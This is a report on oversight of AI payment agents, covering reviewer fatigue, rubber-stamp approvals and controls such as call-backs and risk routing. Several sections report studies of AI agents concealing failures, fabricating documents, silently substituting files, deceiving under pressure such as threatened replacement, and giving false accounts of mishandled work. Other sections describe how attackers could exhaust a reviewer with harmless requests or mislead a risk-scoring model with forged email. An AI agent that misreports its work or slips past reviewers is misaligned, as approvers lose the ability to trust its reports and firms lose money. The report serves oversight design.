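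| What the agent did | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could not open the file, but answered without disclosing this | 62.5% | 27.5% (GPT-4.1) | 97.5% (Kimi K2) |
| Found that the file lacked the answer, but gave one anyway | 76.4% | 55.0% (Llama 3.1) | 90.0% (Kimi K2) |
| Used a similarly named file without disclosing the switch | 53.6% | 2.5% (Llama 3.1) | 90.0% (GLM-4.5) |
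| Fabricated a document that did not exist online | About 45% | 0% (GPT-5) | 70.0% (DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus) |

The undisclosed switch is perhaps the most worrying for payments. An agent that could not open the current vendor record might compare the invoice with an old copy and report that the bank details agree. GPT-5 still often wrote a substitute document, but it scored zero for fabrication because it labelled the document as synthetic, so a reader could tell.

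Rigid forms seem to make the problem worse. Many of the tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as a choice from a list. When the researchers removed this requirement for three models, the share of failures that went undisclosed fell from 87.5–95.0% to 47.5–72.5%. An approval screen that accepts only "yes" or "no" beside "bank details verified" may therefore encourage a false answer. Telling the same three models not to guess and to report problems also helped, but 25–50% of failures still went undisclosed.

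Those models date from 2025 or earlier. In *DECEPEVAL*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer ones, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4-Pro. They counted an agent as deceptive if it pursued its goal by misrepresenting facts it had received. It is hard to say whether a model intends to deceive, but the approver reads the same false statement either way.

When agents had to use tools and report the results, misreporting in routine versions of the tasks ranged from 2.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 23.8% for DeepSeek V4-Pro. The range was wider in longer tasks, where new facts forced agents to revise earlier work. GPT-5.6 Sol misreported in 1.5% of these and Claude Opus 5 in 58.3%. A newer or more capable model therefore does not necessarily report more reliably.

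Xu and colleagues then gave the agents a reason or an opening to misreport, such as a reward, a threat of replacement or a conflict between goals. Across the nine models, the average rate of misreporting rose from 9.8% to 51.3% in the tool tasks and from 31.3% to 87.0% in the longer ones. In scenarios from finance and organizational management, it reached 72.7%. One opening, much like the one a firm with rubber-stamp approvals offers, was a system that checked only whether the attachments were complete and relied on the agent's own report of its review.

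These figures do not measure how often an agent misreports in a normal working week. Both research teams designed tasks that were hard to complete honestly or made misreporting tempting, and most invoices present neither problem. Both teams also relied on an AI judge. Xu and colleagues compared theirs with human judgments on 100 cases and found 97% agreement.

Evidence from coding supports the same conclusion. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which agents skipped files they had to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, they claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap, so just over half of all runs ended with a misleading report. The paper also cites a test with faulty tools in which agents flagged explicit errors 91% of the time, but only 59% of the time when the wrong value looked plausible, as a wrong bank account number would.

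Agents have misreported in real use too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* classified how coding agents reacted after mishandling files. In cases where the reaction was known, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had happened, 21% acknowledged the harm and 11% gave a false account, such as invented test results. The cases come from complaints and security reports, so they overrepresent bad behaviour. An approver would be more likely to deal with an agent that had not noticed its mistake than with one that gave a false account of it, but neither would warn the approver.

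The newest models have been tested mainly on what they do, not on what they report. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) gave 12 models office tasks in which company records determined whether an action was allowed. In one task, a supervisor asks the agent to approve a payment of 86,400. The standing limit is 100,000, but a separate notice has lowered it to 50,000. Across all tasks, the models avoided the forbidden action in 88.0% of the runs that contained one. GPT-6 Astra did so in 99.1% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 96.3%, but both also left some legitimate work unfinished.

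Six of the models took the restricted action in 10.3% of runs when the deciding record was missing, compared with 3.5% when the records showed that they lacked permission. Four privacy tasks accounted for most of this gap. Without them, it shrank to 1.8 percentage points, which could be chance, so we can't conclude much about payments in particular. Missing evidence is still a difficult problem for an approver, because a screen that lists what the agent found doesn't show that a document is missing.

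### Bybit: several signers and a false screen

A false display can mislead an approver even when the agent is honest and its log is complete. In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. Moving the money required several people to sign, as in dual authorization. The signers saw what looked like a routine transfer between the exchange's own wallets, but the transaction they signed gave the thieves control of the wallet that held the money.

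No payment agent was involved. The signers were not necessarily careless, because they could have studied the transfer closely on their screens and found nothing wrong. Adding more signers who saw the same display would have given little extra protection, and the same applies to adding approvers who all rely on one agent's summary.

The signers needed an independent view of what they were signing. That would not be enough in the carton example, because the agent had changed the vendor record on Monday. Even if the bank's release screen showed the finance officer the exact account that would receive the $17,480, the account would match the changed record.

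## What happens to review as agents originate more payments?

The finance officer in the carton example could discover Monday's bank change only by opening the vendor record, finding the email behind the new account and phoning the supplier, which might take ten minutes. An officer has time for that when approving a handful of payments, but not when approving several hundred, unless something singles that payment out.

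### Four hours a day for approvals

Suppose an approver has four hours a day, or 14,400 seconds, to approve payments. The last column of the table is calculated at 33.2 seconds per decision, the median time in the four-screen study for volunteers who used the most helpful screen. Those volunteers caught 75.8% of malicious requests.

| Payments a day | Seconds available for each | Approvers needed at 33.2 seconds each |
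|---|---|---|
| 100 | 144 | 0.2 |
| 400 | 36 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 14.4 | 2.3 |
| 4,000 | 3.6 | 9.2 |

At 400 payments a day, one approver can just keep up. This estimate is probably optimistic, because a few slow decisions can add far more time than the median suggests. One ten-minute investigation takes as long as reviewing 17 other payments. At 4,000 a day, the approver has less than a quarter of the 16.3 seconds for each payment that volunteers took with the plainest screen, and those volunteers approved more than half of the malicious requests.

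The firm could hire eight more approvers, but that would cancel much of the saving from using an agent. It could also have its one approver spend 36 seconds each on a random tenth of the payments and release the rest unread. If the approver caught 75.8% of the bad payments in that tenth, the firm would catch 7.6% of all bad payments. Nobody seems to have measured whether spending 3.6 seconds on every payment would do better. In that time an approver can notice an absurd amount but can't open a vendor record.

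### Mortgage affidavits and insurance claims

Other industries have asked people to sign off on thousands of decisions prepared by someone or something else, as US mortgage companies did in the years before 2010. In many states, a lender had to go to court to foreclose, and it usually proved the debt with an affidavit in which an employee swore to have personal knowledge of the facts. Jeffrey Stephan, who worked for GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed about 10,000 foreclosure documents a month. Had he done nothing else for eight hours every working day, he would have had about a minute for each. He also admitted signing affidavits without checking most of what they said. The press called this practice "robo-signing."

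In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and two other federal regulators published their examination of 14 mortgage servicers, the companies that collect loan payments. They found employees who had sworn to facts they did not know and notaries who had not watched them sign. In the about 2,800 foreclosure files the regulators reviewed, the borrowers were seriously behind on their payments and the servicers generally had the documents needed to foreclose. But some foreclosures should not have gone ahead, for instance because the borrower was protected as a member of the armed forces or was keeping up payments under a trial agreement.

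An employee who signed everything was therefore right most of the time, just as the approver who accepts all 1,000 payments is right in 995 cases. The employee was wrong in the exceptional cases, where the borrower needed somebody to read the file. In 2012, the five largest servicers agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states. It covered many abuses besides robo-signing, so the sum does not measure the harm from the unread affidavits.

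Some signatures were not made by the person named. Lorraine Brown, who ran a document company called DocX, pleaded guilty in 2012 to a scheme in which employees signed other people's names. The scheme produced more than a million false documents, according to the Justice Department. As at the State Bank of Bellingham, approvals were recorded under the names of people who had not given them.

ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that the health insurer Cigna used software called PxDx to propose which claims to deny. It compared the diagnosis on a claim with a list of tests and procedures that Cigna would pay for. When they did not match, the claim went to a company doctor, who could reject many at once. According to internal records, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in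 total.

Cigna disputed the report, saying that PxDx sped up payment for common, fairly cheap procedures and that the review happened after treatment, so it did not deny anyone care. Patients sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of their case proceed. The patients argued that approving an algorithm's results in bulk broke their insurance plans' promise that a medical director would decide whether treatment was necessary. The ruling did not establish how long any doctor spent on a claim, because a judge at that stage assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true.

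In both cases, people formally approved decisions too quickly to check them properly, but payment approvers have different incentives. Wrongful foreclosures hurt borrowers and wrongful denials hurt patients, while the companies saved time or money. When an approver releases a payment to a thief, the approver's own firm usually bears the loss. Firms therefore have more reason to notice rubber-stamp approvals of payments, though they may do so only after a loss.

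### When a review is worth its cost

If a firm can't examine every payment, it has to decide which ones are worth an approver's time. Let *p* be the chance that a payment is bad, *L* the loss that a refusal would avoid, *d* the catch rate and *c* the cost of one review. On average, a review pays for itself when:

p·L·d > c

Suppose 1 payment in 2,000 is bad and a review costs $1, or 36 seconds of an approver's time at $100 an hour. For review to save more than it costs, *L* must be more than about $14,700 with the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, or about $2,640 with the 75.8% catch rate of the four-screen study. These inputs are illustrative. Neither catch rate comes from payments, and a firm's share of bad payments could be much higher or lower than 1 in 2,000.

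The $17,480 carton invoice passes both tests, but only barely at the lower catch rate, where the average benefit of a review is $1.19. It would fail if the firm could expect to recover a third of the money. *L* can be much smaller than the payment. A genuine supplier who is paid twice will often return the extra money or deduct it from the next bill, while a thief won't.

Refusing good payments costs money too. If *f* is the false rejection rate and *h* is the cost of each false rejection, the rule becomes:

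p·L·d > c + (1 − p)·f·h

The next table shows how large the avoidable loss must be for a review to be worthwhile. Anthropic did not publish a false rejection rate for its testers, so the first row uses 3%, the share of prompts that users of its coding agent reject in ordinary work. The second row uses the 14.2% rate from the four-screen study.

| Approver | False rejections cost nothing | Each costs $10 | Each costs $50 |
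|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 13.6%, wrongly refuses 3% | $14,700 | $19,100 | $36,800 |
| Catches 75.8%, wrongly refuses 14.2% | $2,640 | $6,380 | $21,400 |

If each false rejection costs $50, false rejections are by far the largest cost of using the more careful approver. A phone call to a supplier might cost $10 in staff time, and a late fee or a delayed delivery could easily cost $50. Half of the requests the volunteers saw were malicious, so a real approver would probably learn to refuse less often than they did, but would then also catch fewer bad payments.

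Faster reviews cost less but usually catch fewer bad payments. A 3.6-second review costs 10 cents instead of $1, so it is better value only if the catch rate falls by less than a factor of ten. The rule also assumes that the firm can bear an occasional large loss, which a small business may not be able to do, and it leaves out the deterrent effect of review on the firm's own staff.

For large payments, the rule strongly favours review. The average business email compromise complaint to the FBI in 2025 reported a loss of about $123,000. At that loss, a $1 review that catches 13.6% of bad payments is worthwhile even if only about 1 payment in 16,700 is bad, ignoring false rejections. But the median payment made by one group of agents was $0.007, and a $1 review would cost about 143 times that.

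### Why reviewing everything can be less safe

The break-even rule treats each review as independent, but an approver who has already read 200 requests may read the next one less carefully. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene as one way that systems of agents can fail. *Oversight Has a Capacity* explores the consequences with a simulation about coding agents, whose actions include deleting files and deploying new software.

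Software first gives each of 125 actions a risk score. Actions that score above a threshold go to a reviewer, and the others run without review. The reviewer's reliability *r* is the chance of stopping a dangerous action, and it depends on ℓ, the number of requests the reviewer has already handled:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

*C* is the reviewer's capacity. If *C* is 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests. Reliability then drops by two percentage points with each further request until it reaches 20%, after 65 requests in total, and stays there.

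A high threshold lets some dangerous actions run without review, and a low one sends the reviewer so many requests that dangerous ones arrive when the reviewer is already tired. The safest threshold is somewhere in between:

| Reviewer's capacity | Policy | Share of actions reviewed | Dangerous actions that got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Safest threshold | 64% | 42% |
| 25 | Review everything | 100% | 57% |

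The simulation involved no people. Its result depends on the assumptions that reviewers tire and that risk scores are at least somewhat informative. If reviewers never tired, reviewing every payment would be best. The result therefore cannot show that a finance department reviews too many payments, or what its limit is.

Some of the simulation's assumptions are clearly unrealistic. The simulated reviewer starts out perfect, while Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. The simulated reviewer also never recovers with rest. Two thirds of the simulated actions were dangerous enough to need a person's approval, a much higher share than in any normal payment queue.

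The paper excludes bank fraud from its argument because the truth usually comes out eventually. A firm can then compare the decisions of people and software with what happened, and use whichever did better. The same applies to many bad payments, since an unpaid supplier will complain. Payment approvers can still get fatigued, but checking their decisions against real outcomes is a better way to measure their performance than a simulation.

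Reviewer fatigue could also help an attacker. In a second simulation, the attacker hid one malicious action behind a series of harmless ones. When the software sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the attack had a 40% chance of success after 50 harmless actions. When it sent only 26%, the attack failed every time until the attacker used about 100 harmless actions. A criminal who can email invoices to a payment agent could similarly send dozens of small, unremarkable bills before a fraudulent one.

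Reviewing fewer payments helps only if the software picks the right ones to skip. Friday's carton payment goes to an approved supplier for a familiar amount, and the bank account matches the one on record. Software that checked only those facts would probably give the payment a low risk score and release it without review.

### Better agents and rarer errors

The share of bad payments will also change as agents improve. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested whether agents can avoid wasting a client's money. It gave 12 AI models the same 80 tasks (960 runs in total). In each task, an agent had a small budget to buy data such as share prices and company filings, then had to submit an answer and an expense report. The sellers were simulated and some were dishonest, but the agents paid with real digital dollars. Software compared each charge with the seller's quote, the data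 delivered and the agent's expense report.

Agents failed 175 of the 960 runs, and 119 of the failures included a payment or budget error. The most common of these errors were paying twice for the same data and paying more than the listed price. When a seller asked an agent to pay again for something it had already bought, the agent paid in 52 of 108 cases.

| Model | Tasks passed (of 80) | Tasks with a money error |
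|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 79 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 58 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 | 28 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36 | 26 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol also made no money errors, but each passed one fewer task than the top three. The differences between models are large enough that a firm's choice of agent could affect its losses more than its choice of approver. An independent repetition would be useful because Chen and colleagues work for BlockRun, which runs the service the agents used to access the models, and because each model tried each task only once.

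One task shows why an approver would struggle to catch such errors. Two agents had each made 12 purchases when a seller demanded a second payment for a filing. Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid another $0.001 and spent $0.013 in total. Claude Opus 5.5 refused, bought the filing elsewhere for $0.010 and spent $0.022 in total. Both stayed within the $0.024 budget. An approver who saw only the totals would have preferred the agent that made the mistake. The approver would have had to check the earlier purchases to see the duplicate.

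A perfect score on 80 tasks is also weaker evidence than it looks. A model that makes a money error in 3% of tasks would still complete 80 without one about 9% of the time. To be 95% confident that errors occur in fewer than 1 task in 2,000, a firm would need to see about 6,000 tasks in a row without an error. Invoices are less often designed to trick the agent than these tasks are, but a single invoice can be worth millions of times as much as a filing sheet.

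If agents do make fewer errors, people will find the remaining ones harder to spot because of the low-prevalence effect. The earlier bell-curve model of suspicion scores gives a rough idea of the effect. Suppose the approver treats a miss as 100 times as bad as a wrong refusal, and bad payments become a tenth as common after the firm switches to an agent.

| For every 10,000 payments | Before the switch | After the switch |
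|---|---|---|
| Bad payments | 50 | 5 |
| Catch rate | 74% | 31% |
| Bad payments the approver stops | 37 | 1.5 |
| Bad payments that get through | 13 | 3.5 |
| Review cost per bad payment stopped, at $1 a review | $270 | $6,500 |

The firm is better off after the switch because fewer bad payments get through. But although the agent is ten times better, losses fall by less than a factor of four, because the approver now catches a smaller share of the bad payments. Each one the approver stops also takes 24 times as much reviewing time. A manager who saw this might well cut the time for approvals, which would lower the catch rate further.

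Better agents would probably also change which bad payments reach an approver. An agent that reliably catches duplicates and wrong prices removes the errors that people can find most easily. Payments to a hijacked supplier's new account would then make up a larger share of what is left, and these can look correct on screen.

Agents still make many mistakes in less orderly tasks. Visa tested 22 models on 15 shopping problems in which the agent had to learn what a customer wanted through conversation. The models failed 42.8% of the runs and still made a purchase in 54% of those failures, or about 23% of all runs. Some of these purchases may have suited the customer, because a run also counted as a failure if the agent had not asked enough questions. Even the best models failed nearly a fifth of their attempts. Errors may become rare in invoice matching but remain common in purchases that depend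 on somebody's preferences.

### How many payments agents make

The most detailed public counts of agent payments come from x402, a system that lets software pay for data or computing as part of a web request. The software usually pays in a stablecoin, a digital currency tied to the dollar, and the transaction appears on a public blockchain. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports figures from the analytics company Chainalysis for Base, the blockchain that carries most of this activity. In mid-2025, x402 had handled only about 1,500 payments there. A little over a year later, it had handled more than 138 million, over 87% of them for less than 10 cents.

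Other researchers have tried to work out how many of these payments are real purchases by agents. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, traced the money on Base over 280 days. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, examined Base and two other blockchains for the analytics company TRM Labs. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* gives adjusted figures for x402 and early figures for a newer system, the Machine Payments Protocol.

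| Source | What it counts | Payments | Value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | x402 on Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | $0.32 |
| Hodge | x402 on three blockchains since May 2025 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | $0.26 |
| Visa | x402 since May 2025, adjusted | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | $0.14 |
| Visa | Machine Payments Protocol, first few weeks | 115,000 | $25,000 | $0.22 |

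Agents buy far less than the number of payments suggests. Ling and colleagues found that 21% of the payments on Base were fictitious, with money going from a wallet to itself or around a closed group. Another 64% stayed within groups of linked wallets. Some of these may be legitimate internal transfers, but they aren't purchases from an outside seller. Inflating the count costs little because the companies that relay the payments cover the network fees, which came to only about $356,000 for all 136.7 million payments. The researchers could show that $187,861 reached a seller they could name, and that at most $20.3 million was independent business.

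Even a genuine purchase may come from a script that repeats the same request every hour rather than from an AI agent. After removing suspicious transfers, Hodge estimated that AI agents made 0.6% to 7.5% of the remaining $25.6 million in transfers, or about $150,000 to $1.9 million since May 2025. The higher figure is less than half of the single wire that Medidata sent to a thief. The estimate may be too low because it assumes that software that always pays the same price is a script, and some agents do that too.

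The growth is also less certain than the Chainalysis total suggests. Ling and colleagues had already counted 136.7 million payments on Base by late June 2026. Unless the two counts use very different rules, the total grew little in the following months.

Nobody approves these payments one at a time. A developer puts money in the agent's wallet, in effect giving the agent a mandate to spend it. Hodge points out that such payments fall below nearly every value limit but exceed nearly every limit on the number of transactions, so rules designed for people's payments don't suit them.

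Card companies have published less. The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* reports that Mastercard's chief executive said agent payments were not yet significant overall but were increasing every week. *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reports that Visa sees promise in purchases between businesses, but that AI-driven commerce remains small there too.

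*AI agents are learning to spend money. Who will handle the payments?* (Adebayo, 2026) cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that agents could mediate $3 trillion to $5 trillion of consumer commerce by 2030. That total would include purchases in which an agent finds the product and a person confirms the payment, so even an accurate forecast wouldn't show how much agents spend without approval.

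None of these figures includes supplier invoices, and there seems to be no public count of how many invoices agents prepare. Replacing a clerk with an agent doesn't by itself increase the number of invoices. The food company still receives one bill for its cartons. But an approver there could have less time for each payment if the company cuts its finance staff because the agent has taken over the clerks' work.

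## Which changes to the approval step help people catch more?

A firm that can't give approvers more time can still change what they check, when they check it and how many requests reach them. Researchers have tested some of these changes on people who supervise software agents or screen baggage, but hardly ever on people who approve supplier payments. The evidence below comes from other fields except where noted.

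### Phoning the supplier before the account changes

In the carton example, Friday's approval failed because nobody had confirmed Monday's change of bank account. Call-back verification addresses this if it happens when somebody adds a payee or changes bank details, rather than when the payment falls due.

The agent may draft the change but can't save it, and the firm holds the supplier's payments in the meantime. An employee calls the phone number on file and asks the supplier to read out the new account number. If the employee read out the account number and asked the supplier to confirm it, the call would be a primed check, like a nurse announcing the dose. A new supplier has no phone number on file, so the employee has to get one from a source the requester doesn't control, such as the colleague who negotiated the contract.

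The evidence for call-backs comes mainly from how known frauds worked. The frauds at Medidata and Pathé ended when someone asked a question through an independent channel, and a phone call would probably have exposed the criminals who had taken over suppliers' email accounts. These cases do not show how often firms make such calls or how many frauds the calls stop.

The cost is easier to estimate. A ten-minute call costs about $17 at $100 an hour. If calling stops 80% of fraudulent changes, and each would otherwise cost the firm one $17,480 invoice, it pays for itself when at least 1 change in 840 is fraudulent. One of the SEC's nine companies paid eight invoices to a false account before anyone noticed. If each fraudulent change cost the firm eight invoices of $17,480, 1 in 6,700 would be enough. The number of calls depends on how often suppliers change banks, so it does not grow when an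 agent makes more payments.

A criminal who knows about the call can ask the firm beforehand to update the supplier's phone number, so the firm should confirm a new phone number as carefully as a new bank account. Staff in a hurry may also record a call they never made, and an agent may report one that never happened, so the phone system's log is better evidence than a ticked box. Calling to confirm a bank account will not catch a duplicate invoice or an inflated price.

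### Sending only the risky payments to a person

Risk-based routing addresses volume and fatigue by keeping routine payments away from the approver. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes software that first refuses whatever a rule forbids, then allows whatever a rule classes as low-risk, and sends the rest to a person. The rules depend on how much damage an action could do and whether anyone could undo it. A large wire to a new foreign account could do a lot of damage and is hard to undo. Paying a regular supplier twice is also costly, but the firm can usually recover the money.

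The earlier break-even rule can be used to choose which payments a person reviews. Suppose a proper review takes three minutes, which costs $5, and catches 70% of bad payments. Ignoring false rejections, a person should review a payment when its chance of being bad, multiplied by the loss a refusal would avoid, exceeds $5 ÷ 0.7, or about $7. The chances and losses in the table are invented.

| Payment | Chance that it is bad | Avoidable loss | Expected loss | Send to a person? |
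|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 to a regular supplier | 1 in 5,000 | $100 | $0.02 | No |
| $17,480 to a regular supplier, old account | 1 in 5,000 | $6,000 | $1.20 | No |
| $17,480 to a regular supplier, account changed this week | 1 in 300 | $17,480 | $58 | Yes |
| $250,000 to a regular supplier, old account | 1 in 5,000 | $80,000 | $16 | Yes |

*AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, warns against letting a language model set the risk level if it reads the untrusted content behind the request. A forged email could then cause the model to rate the payment as safe. AWS recommends using fixed rules to set the level. A model's rating is an optional addition, which the rules check again. A cautious firm could let the model raise a payment's risk level but never lower it.

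This is engineering advice, and the closest experiment gives it little support. In Yan's study, a model approved eight routine actions for one group. That group spent an average of 120 seconds on approvals, compared with 142 for the group that saw everything, but it caught no more of the bad requests.

Routing also misses whatever the risk rules miss, as with Friday's carton payment. Adding the account's age to the rules would fix that case, but nobody can predict every case the rules will miss. Criminals can also learn the limits and split a $60,000 theft into smaller payments, so the rules should consider the total each payee receives over several weeks.

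The approval step needs a separate rule for missing records. The monitor in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* can return "unknown" as well as "allowed" and "violation," so missing evidence does not count as a sign of safety. Similarly, a payment firm could have a person review any payment that has no record of a call-back.

### Approving a plan or a spending mandate

Approvers may also do better with a few large decisions than with hundreds of small ones. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reviews systems that replace step-by-step prompts with one decision about a whole plan. Devin, a coding agent, asks for approval of its plan and later of the finished code. For a Friday payment run, the plan might list the number of suppliers, the expected total and every account that has changed since the last run. The approver would then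 check the finished file against the plan. Claude Code users refuse 39% of plans, but this doesn't show that they catch the bad ones.

Yan tested a version of a spending mandate with 35 people. Before supervising an imaginary assistant, they chose "allow," "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, including spending money. This reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9.

The group with rules let more bad requests through. It blocked about 40% of the actions that went beyond the assigned tasks, compared with about 60% for people asked to approve every action. After adjustment, the gap was 20.1 percentage points, with a plausible range of 8.1 to 32.1. Some later recruits could only join the group with rules, so the comparison is not fully randomized.

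Participants had mostly used the rules to postpone their decisions, choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, including 31 of the 35 about money. When the assistant did ask, they approved more readily than the people who had set no rules. Nineteen of 31 accepted the $12 travel insurance, compared with 12 of 34. People had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. Setting the rules may have made people feel protected, but Yan's study can't establish why they approved more readily.

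A firm's mandate can make more difference. For the packaging supplier, it might allow up to $20,000 per invoice and $60,000 a month, payable only into the account an employee confirmed by phone. If somebody reviews the mandate every three months, the firm can lose at most $180,000 between reviews.

Whoever sets the limits then has to make the judgment, and can get it wrong. An invoice for 4,000 cartons when only 3,800 arrived overcharges the firm by $920 but is well within the mandate. People also tend to set limits too loosely. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule for shell commands. By its count, 5% allow any command, and another 43% have rules with nearly the same effect.

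AWS advises firms to tie each standing permission to a specific operation, keep it revocable, and either exclude riskier operations or have someone reconfirm them regularly. Software also should not infer a mandate from past approvals because, as Salerno and colleagues point out, repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. For example, an "always allow" button that appears after ten careless approvals would let the approver turn them into a standing permission.

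### Asking for confirmation earlier

Most firms ask for approval at the end, when the payment is ready to go. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) studied whether people should check an agent's work sooner. In a preliminary study of eight people, seven disliked checking only at the end. When the result was wrong, they usually read through the steps from the beginning until they found the mistake.

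The researchers built a model that chooses when to ask. In simplified form, an extra check saves time when:

q·s > t

Here *q* is the chance that the agent has already made a mistake, *s* is the time saved by finding it now instead of at the end, and *t* is the time the check takes. The full model works backwards from the last step to find the fastest set of checks.

Forty-eight people supervised a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Each did every task once with intermediate checks and once with a single check at the end. Six of each person's seven trials contained an error. Intermediate checks reduced the average time from 264.7 seconds to 228.9, or 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred them. They cut the time by about 29% when the agent's mistake came early and by only about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5%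 when it came late.

Zhou and colleagues measured efficiency and did not test whether people catch more bad requests when asked earlier. Their simulated agents were also much less reliable than a good payment agent. They got each step right 87.5% to 93% of the time, which over 8 to 16 steps means a mistake in about two thirds of tasks. Suppose instead that a payment agent errs once in 2,000 payments and that finding the error early saves ten minutes. An extra check would then save an average of 0.3 seconds per payment, far less than the check takes. A firm using a model that counted only time would skip the check, even if the rare error cost $17,480.

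Zhou and colleagues suggest adding money and risk to their model, and making checks mandatory for high-stakes actions however accurate the agent appears. Changing a supplier's bank account is a good candidate. They also assume that once a person confirms a step, all earlier steps were correct. But if an employee rubber-stamped Monday's bank change, that approval could make Friday's approver even less likely to question the account. An early request for approval therefore needs its own evidence, such as the phone call.

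### Judging before seeing the agent's answer

An approver who reads the agent's conclusion first may never form an independent one. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with an AI agent. For some decisions with more than one reasonable answer, the researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favour. The analysts took that option 86% of the time. They would have taken it about 50% of the time if there were two equally attractive options and the agent had no influence.

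The remedy is to hide the agent's recommendation until the approver has recorded a judgment. In the carton example, the manager would enter how many cartons arrived before seeing the quantity on the invoice, and the software would then show any difference. Some warehouses already do this with a "blind count," in which staff count a delivery without knowing how much was ordered.

The trial shows how strongly an agent can influence experts, but not that recording a judgment first would prevent this. The analysts' choices also had no single right answer, unlike a count of the cartons in a delivery. The method takes time, and it only works for someone who has separate information. A finance officer whose only information about the supplier comes from the agent's file has to guess or copy. Busy staff may also skip the independent part, as nurses at the children's hospital did in 99% of the checks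 that policy required.

### Planting false payments

Approvers rarely learn that they have missed something, and bad payments are too rare to keep them looking. Airport screeners have the same two problems. Many airports use threat image projection, software that adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of an ordinary bag. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes an early American version with nearly 2,400 images. If a screener missed one, the system stopped the conveyor belt, showed a message that the threat was fictional, and required the screener to search the bag. The aviation regulator collected the results.

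The false invoices suggested earlier could work in the same way, so that an approver who accepted one would find out at once.

The tests need to be varied as well as numerous. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends a large library of images that represents the items screeners need to find. A firm that planted only duplicate invoices would learn how well its approvers catch duplicates, but little about how well they catch hijacked bank accounts.

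Approvers may learn to recognize the tests. If every false invoice comes from an unfamiliar supplier, approvers can catch them all and still miss a forged bill from a familiar one. Copies of genuine requests with one material change are harder to recognize as tests. If the tests look like real fraud, it does no harm for approvers to know that they exist and examine every payment more closely as a result.

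Results from people who know they are being tested can still be misleading. In *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, Wauters (2026) analysed more than 40,000 runs of a browser game in which players approved or denied commands under time pressure. Players caught about two thirds of the threats, compared with 13.6% for Anthropic's testers, who didn't know which behaviour mattered. But about 34% of the game's commands were threats, and the players and commands differed from Anthropic's, so knowing about the test explains at most part of the gap.

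Some players did well only by refusing too many safe commands. About 35% caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands.

### Slower clicks and shorter sessions

Disabling the Approve button for a few seconds is a simple way to prevent reflexive approval, but an approver can wait without reading. In visual-search experiments by Wolfe's group, making people respond more slowly did not solve the problem that they miss more targets when targets are rare. A ten-second wait on each of 4,000 payments a day would also take more than 11 hours of staff time daily.

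Delaying the payment after approval may be more useful than delaying the approval itself. A firm could hold the first payment to a changed account for three working days and notify the supplier's earlier contacts. In several of the frauds described earlier, a supplier, a bank or a head office noticed the problem after approvers had released the money. A hold would give them time to object, but it would also make some genuine payments late.

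Limiting session length addresses fatigue. The EU lets airport staff screen X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a stretch. According to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, little is known about how performance changes over time, and longer sessions would suit many airports. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for airport security, cites a study of working screeners whose detection rate began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high, by 2% at first and then faster.

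That decline is small compared with the fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers after 50 prompts. Screeners are trained for the task and do nothing else while they work, whereas the testers were trying to write software. Neither figure gives the right cap for payments, but a firm could find its own by comparing catch rates for tests planted early and late in a session.

Capping approvals per session doesn't reduce the number of payments that need review. At 50 approvals per session, reviewing 4,000 payments a day would take 80 sessions. If the software released the unreviewed payments, the cap would only replace the approver's rubber-stamping with automatic approval. AWS recommends that an operation normally stay blocked if no reviewer responds in time, but for payments this soon becomes impractical unless routing has already reduced the queue.

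### A design for 4,000 payments a day

Suppose a firm pays 20,000 suppliers and works 250 days a year. Each supplier changes banks once every five years on average, and 2,000 new suppliers join each year. That makes 16 bank changes and 8 new suppliers per working day. The other figures in the table are also assumptions that a real firm would replace with its own.

| Item | Number per day | Who acts | Minutes each | Total minutes |
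|---|---|---|---|---|
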